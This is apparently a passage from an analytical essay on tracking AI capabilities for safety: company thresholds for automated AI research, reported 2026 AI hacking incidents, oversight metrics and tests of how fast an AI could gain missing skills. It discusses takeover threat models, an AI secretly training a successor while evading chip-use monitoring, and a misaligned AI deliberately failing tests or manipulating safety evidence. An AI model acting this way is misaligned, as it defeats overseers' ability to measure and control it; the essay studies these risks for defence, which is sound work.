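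The comparison is still not entirely fair, because breaking into one company is a much smaller task than training a better frontier model. The agents in July were also already working on hacking tests, whereas nobody has given an AI thousands of chips and let it choose what to train. If developers had given AI systems equal freedom in both fields, the gap might have been smaller, but it probably would not have disappeared, because research agents still often need help with tasks that last a few hours.

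Other dangerous skills have not emerged in a simple order. By June 2026, AI could be more persuasive than expert humans in short conversations, though not necessarily over months, and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons had not been crossed. No comparable test exists for strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. The events of 2026 are consistent with that, but the gap between hacking and AI research looks more like months than decades.

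This is consistent with the argument for a master capability, which doesn't require AI research ability to come first, but it counts against monitoring AI research ability alone. In July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company, an overseer who asked only whether AI could build its own successor would have correctly answered no.

Hacking's early arrival also matters, because an AI that can already hack when it becomes a capable researcher has a better chance of stealing the chips and weights that research ability doesn't supply. But the early break-ins also gave a warning while AI systems still depended on people for research. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which let it move more staff to security, and it says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. An AI that later tried to take over Anthropic's computers would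 find fewer ways in than in July.

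## Which capabilities to track

AI companies have had to decide which capabilities to track because their safety policies call for extra safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a separate threshold for AI research. They also have thresholds for other dangers, so none of them acts as if the collapse claim were fully true. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies followed Anthropic in adopting this kind of safety policy, and the policies became a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

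### How companies define the threshold

A threshold for AI research can depend on what AI systems can do or on how fast AI is progressing. All three companies use both.

| Company | What AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman AI research scientist | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
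| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation |

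OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. The second rule matters more for AI research, because a company can use a model in its own laboratory without releasing it. OpenAI tracks AI research because faster progress could create risks more quickly than its oversight could deal with them. Google DeepMind is similarly concerned that progress could become fast enough to be destabilising and that powerful AI could spread unsafely.

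*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the framework for never defining the safeguards that Critical requires, or what would make a research scientist superhuman. It also points out that by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside groups had tested its biology and hacking abilities, but none had evaluated self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In September, though, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the April 2025 edition.

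Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the broader danger of AI automating research in any field where rapid progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It thinks AI systems are probably better suited to this field than to the others and that their ability in it is easier to assess. It also warns that automated AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop "very quickly".

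Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In February 2026, it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold as it was then defined, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress doesn't speed up because something else is slowing it down. By November, the company was considering another update, intended to keep people in control of how it develops its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

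Anthropic can keep developing AI after crossing the threshold, but it commits to delaying development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. The policy recommends that any developer at this level have security that even its own chief executive couldn't get around, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Anthropic must also get an outside review if the public version of its risk report leaves out important information.

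The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code puts the ability to automate AI research in a separate, longer list of capabilities that could contribute to such risks. That list also includes the ability to learn new tasks adaptively, which is close to fast general learning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers under the code's four headings and no separate tier for AI research.

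### Three reasons to single out AI research

METR began to develop tests of AI research ability because it argued that the risk from systems that can substantially improve themselves is hard to bound. If a model fails a hacking test, its developer can normally put a limit on the harm to expect from it, but not if the model could train itself to hack. METR feared that dangerous abilities would then appear faster than people could protect themselves.

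The risk may be limited even if the limit is hard to establish. A developer might show that its AI would need 10,000 chips for two months to become a good hacker, and that staff would notice anyone using that many chips. The developer could then bound the risk again, for as long as the estimate remained accurate. METR's argument is therefore a reason to measure both an AI's research ability and how easily it can convert that ability into other skills.

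*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives a more practical reason. A tripwire is a capability that triggers a developer's commitment to have certain safeguards in place, and to delay its work if they aren't ready. Karnofsky wanted a short list, so he left out capabilities for which another could serve as a proxy or an early warning. An AI that could do research by itself in many fields might create many dangers, and he used AI research as a proxy for all of them.

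This works if AI becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at research in chemistry or engineering. That seems likely, since AI research involves less waiting. But nobody knows whether the warning would come weeks ahead or years ahead. AI research is also a poor proxy for skills that have little to do with research, such as persuasion. Karnofsky kept five other tripwires:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
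- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective;
- greatly improving such a state's hacking operations;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws.

The third reason is that people may have less time to respond. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, argues that accelerating AI progress makes every other danger harder to manage. Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away at today's pace, and a defence against it takes 12 months to prepare. If progress becomes three times as fast, the ability arrives after eight months and the defence is four months late. This is true whether the AI has its own aims or does what its developer asks.

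Forethought adds that companies usually have to wait for new chips, which gives everyone else some time, and can roughly judge a rival's progress by how many chips it has. Rapid software progress would remove both restraints.

The three reasons call for different measurements. If the concern is that risk is hard to bound, it is most useful to measure what an AI can do without help. For an early warning, a low threshold is best, even if it causes some false alarms. If the concern is response time, the relevant measure is the pace of progress, whatever its cause. Anthropic's July revision fits the response-time argument well, because steady progress leaves as much time to prepare as before. It fits METR's argument less well, because an AI could be a powerful researcher at a company whose overall progress had not sped up.

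The cause of an acceleration can also be hard to establish. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Knowing the cause helps predict whether progress will keep accelerating, but it matters much less to someone who has only eight months to do 12 months of preparation.

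### How fast is too fast

Forethought considers AI very dangerous once it makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. It recommends that a company pause at twice the 2020–2023 pace unless strong safeguards are already in place. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, but a quite different one, because it applies to overall progress, which includes the effect of more computing power.

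Anthropic illustrates its definition with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of ordinary software progress in one year, the pace that Forethought considers very dangerous.

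More generally, if software and computing power usually contribute equally and only software speeds up, then:

software pace = 2 × overall pace − 1

The table applies this to each threshold. The last column shows how long an AI would need, at the software pace, to do the 24 months of research in the earlier hypothetical case, excluding waiting time.

| Threshold | Overall pace | Software pace | Time for 24 months of research |
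|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's warning sign | 1.5 times | 2 times | 12 months |
| Forethought's danger level | 2 times | 3 times | 8 months |
| Anthropic's doubling | 2 times | 3 times | 8 months |
| OpenAI's Critical pace | 5 times | 9 times | 2.7 months |

In that case, the AI had six months before somebody intervened. By the time progress reached OpenAI's Critical pace, the AI could already have gained a missing skill and had more than three months left. OpenAI might act sooner if it judged that it had a superhuman research scientist, which is the other half of its definition of Critical. These figures are rough, because the companies measure progress in different ways and software may contribute more than half of it.

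It also takes time to detect that a threshold based on pace has been crossed. Forethought's warning sign is three years of software progress in 18 months, since a shorter burst might be a fluke. Forethought would accept one year of progress in six months if AI is very likely to be the cause. Anthropic avoided this delay in November by acting on its forecast.

The pace of AI research might rise so suddenly that it triples before anyone has measured a doubling. Forethought therefore recommends a second warning sign based on tests of ability. For example, a company might give each new model ten AI research tasks to do alone. If the model fails more than half of them, the company could argue that the model won't greatly speed up research. A model that fails the test must be very unlikely to triple the pace, but the test doesn't have to measure the acceleration accurately.

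### What a threshold for AI research misses

Hacking by AI models caused harm in July 2026, before any company had declared that it had reached its AI research threshold. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, but its policy has no threshold for hacking or persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. A company can manage risks like hacking under other policies, but a threshold for AI research would not have prompted it to.

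The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical level for AI that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It kept biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second group of less understood risks, such as autonomous replication, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. If an AI could persuade AI researchers to help it, as some of Bostrom's readers suggested, then persuasion is worth tracking even if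 self-improvement is the only concern.

A threshold for AI research is also little help in predicting which danger comes next. The same is true of a broader measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes as a shared standard for the industry. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation of a model's IQ and wants developers to use it alongside other tests. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Exame reports that Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

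Bostrom's objection to IQ also applies to perplexity. Reaching a certain perplexity might be a good reason to slow down, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether to prepare for hacking or for a new pathogen. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, and developers who test on different data can't compare their results directly.

The strongest reason to keep tracking separate skills is that most defences work against only one kind of threat. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can help stop a pathogen but not a cyberattack or a campaign of manipulation. An AI with a master capability could choose whichever route people had neglected, so defenders would have to prepare for several at once. They would still need a list of separate skills to do this, even if a single capability could give the AI all of them.

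Defences take time too. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but Britain and the United States first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months later, after trials and the start of manufacturing. Even an extremely good AI researcher could have saved only a few days on the design. People can build some other defences after the threat appears. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where banks could respond to early incidents by spending more on detection before the losses became too large. Tracking separate skills is most valuable where the defence is slow to build and the first incident could be a catastrophe.

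If a company controls the chips and the weights and can switch a dangerous system off, it doesn't need to know whether the system would have used hacking or a virus. That is a good reason to spend heavily on control, even though OpenAI's new monitoring, Constantin reports, adds about 20% in computing overhead. But this defence protects only against systems that a careful company still controls. If weights are stolen or a developer elsewhere takes fewer precautions, society would need the vaccines and the repaired software.

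### Metrics of automated research

Most tests of AI research ability measure software engineering, and their scores don't show how much a company relies on AI or whether people can still check the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of metrics. The table shows what the main ones could reveal.

| Metric | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
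| AI scores on research tests | Which tasks AI could take over before a company hands them over |
| Controlled trials with people and AI | Whether good test scores bring real gains |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps, and whether safety teams benefit as much as others |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people still do, and how much time they spend checking AI's work |
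| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps to choose the direction of research |
| Reviews of past oversight | How often errors by AI escaped human checks |
| Incidents of subversion by AI | Whether AI systems have worked against their overseers |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff, and how many people remain to supervise it |
| Division of computing power | How much goes to AI researchers, experiments and safety |
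| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to chips |
| Lists of AI permissions | What an AI system could reach if it tried to misbehave |

Several of these metrics track what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by freeing people's time and giving them better tools. If a company used AI for more of its important decisions while errors were becoming more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

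A single metric can easily mislead. Suppose a company spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on chips, so capital's share of the spending is 70%. If it then spends $1.7 billion on chips and the same amount on researchers, the share rises to 85%. The company may be using AI researchers instead of hiring more people, or it may just be running bigger experiments. Figures on how it divides its computing power between AI researchers and experiments would distinguish the two cases.

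Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a follow-up to its September post, reports that agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. An AI would have to both launch and monitor training runs to train a successor in secret.

The same report describes a useful way to measure dependence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This suggests OpenAI may be fairly close to the dependence threshold that Clymer and colleagues set at half a company's technical staff, though researchers may say they would give up more colleagues than they actually would.

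Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI laboratories to report indicators of self-improvement publicly.

### Measuring conversion

None of the metrics in the table shows how quickly an AI could gain a skill it lacks. An evaluator could measure this directly by choosing a harmless skill the AI is weak at, giving the AI a fixed number of chips and no human help, and recording how long it takes to reach expert level.

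The evaluator should record research time and waiting time separately. As an invented example, suppose an AI needs ten days of research and one day of waiting to learn to find flaws in an unfamiliar kind of software, and 15 days of research and 60 days of waiting to learn to negotiate with paid volunteers. If the next model does research five times as fast, the first skill takes three days instead of 11, while the second takes 63 instead of 75. An evaluator who tested only the first skill would conclude that conversion had become almost four times as fast and might wrongly assume the same of negotiation.

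Repeating the test with different numbers of chips would show whether the AI could do the work secretly. If it needs 500 chips to learn a skill, and the company's monitoring reliably detects unexplained use of more than 100, the company has some protection. The company loses that protection if a later model needs only 50, even if that model scores the same on ordinary hacking tests.

The evaluator should also count how often a person has to step in, and check whether the AI becomes worse at anything else. A second version of the test could measure fast general learning by denying the AI access to its weights and giving it only practice at the task.

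Such tests can mislead because harmless skills may be easier to learn than the dangerous ones they represent. A misaligned AI might also fail on purpose, and Anthropic warns that at this level of ability, AI manipulation could have produced much of the evidence about an AI's safety. To check for this, human researchers could try to train the same skill into the same model. If they succeeded easily where the AI had failed, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that it had failed on purpose.

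Full tests would be expensive, but evaluators wouldn't always have to run them. For each tripwire, Karnofsky proposes defining a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, and then using cheaper tests of the abilities that the limit eval requires. For example, an AI that can't build a reliable way to score its own practice tasks probably can't use its research ability to gain a new skill.

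### Dividing ten units of effort

An invented example shows how the choice of what to track depends on whether the collapse claim is true. An evaluator has ten units of effort to divide among four areas: AI research ability, conversion speed, separate dangerous skills such as hacking and persuasion, and conditions other than skill, such as access to chips. There are three possible cases:

- Full collapse: an AI that is good enough at AI research will gain any missing skill in time, though it still needs chips and access.
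- Partial collapse: it will gain some skills in time but not others.
- No collapse: it can't gain any missing skill in time.

Each area has a weight, which is the value of the first unit of effort spent on it. The value grows with the square root of the effort, so four units are worth only twice as much as one. The total value is highest when each area's share of the effort is proportional to the square of its weight. The weights are made up for illustration. The table shows the units of effort for each area, rounded, with the weight in brackets.

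| Case | AI research | Conversion speed | Separate skills | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collapse | 5.3 (4) | 1.3 (2) | 0.3 (1) | 3.0 (3) |
| Partial collapse | 1.5 (2) | 3.5 (3) | 3.5 (3) | 1.5 (2) |
| No collapse | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 7.3 (4) | 1.8 (2) |
| Unsure | 2.1 (2.2) | 2.5 (2.4) | 3.4 (2.8) | 2.1 (2.2) |

Conversion speed gets the most effort under partial collapse, because the evaluator then most needs to know which skills the AI could gain in time. The last row is for an evaluator who gives partial collapse a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2. Its weights are averages of the weights above and are fairly even.

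The even split is also the safest. An evaluator who plans for full collapse when there is none gets only about 62% of the best split's value, and so does one who makes the opposite mistake. The even split gets at least 87% in all three cases. An evaluator who doesn't have to commit all ten units at once could do better still by measuring conversion first, which would help show which case applies.

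These weights reflect only what the evaluator learns about whether a takeover is possible. Someone who also has to decide which vaccines to develop or which software to repair needs to know more about the separate skills. If this need raised the weight of the separate skills under full collapse from 1 to 3, their share would rise from 0.3 units to 2.4, more than conversion speed would get.
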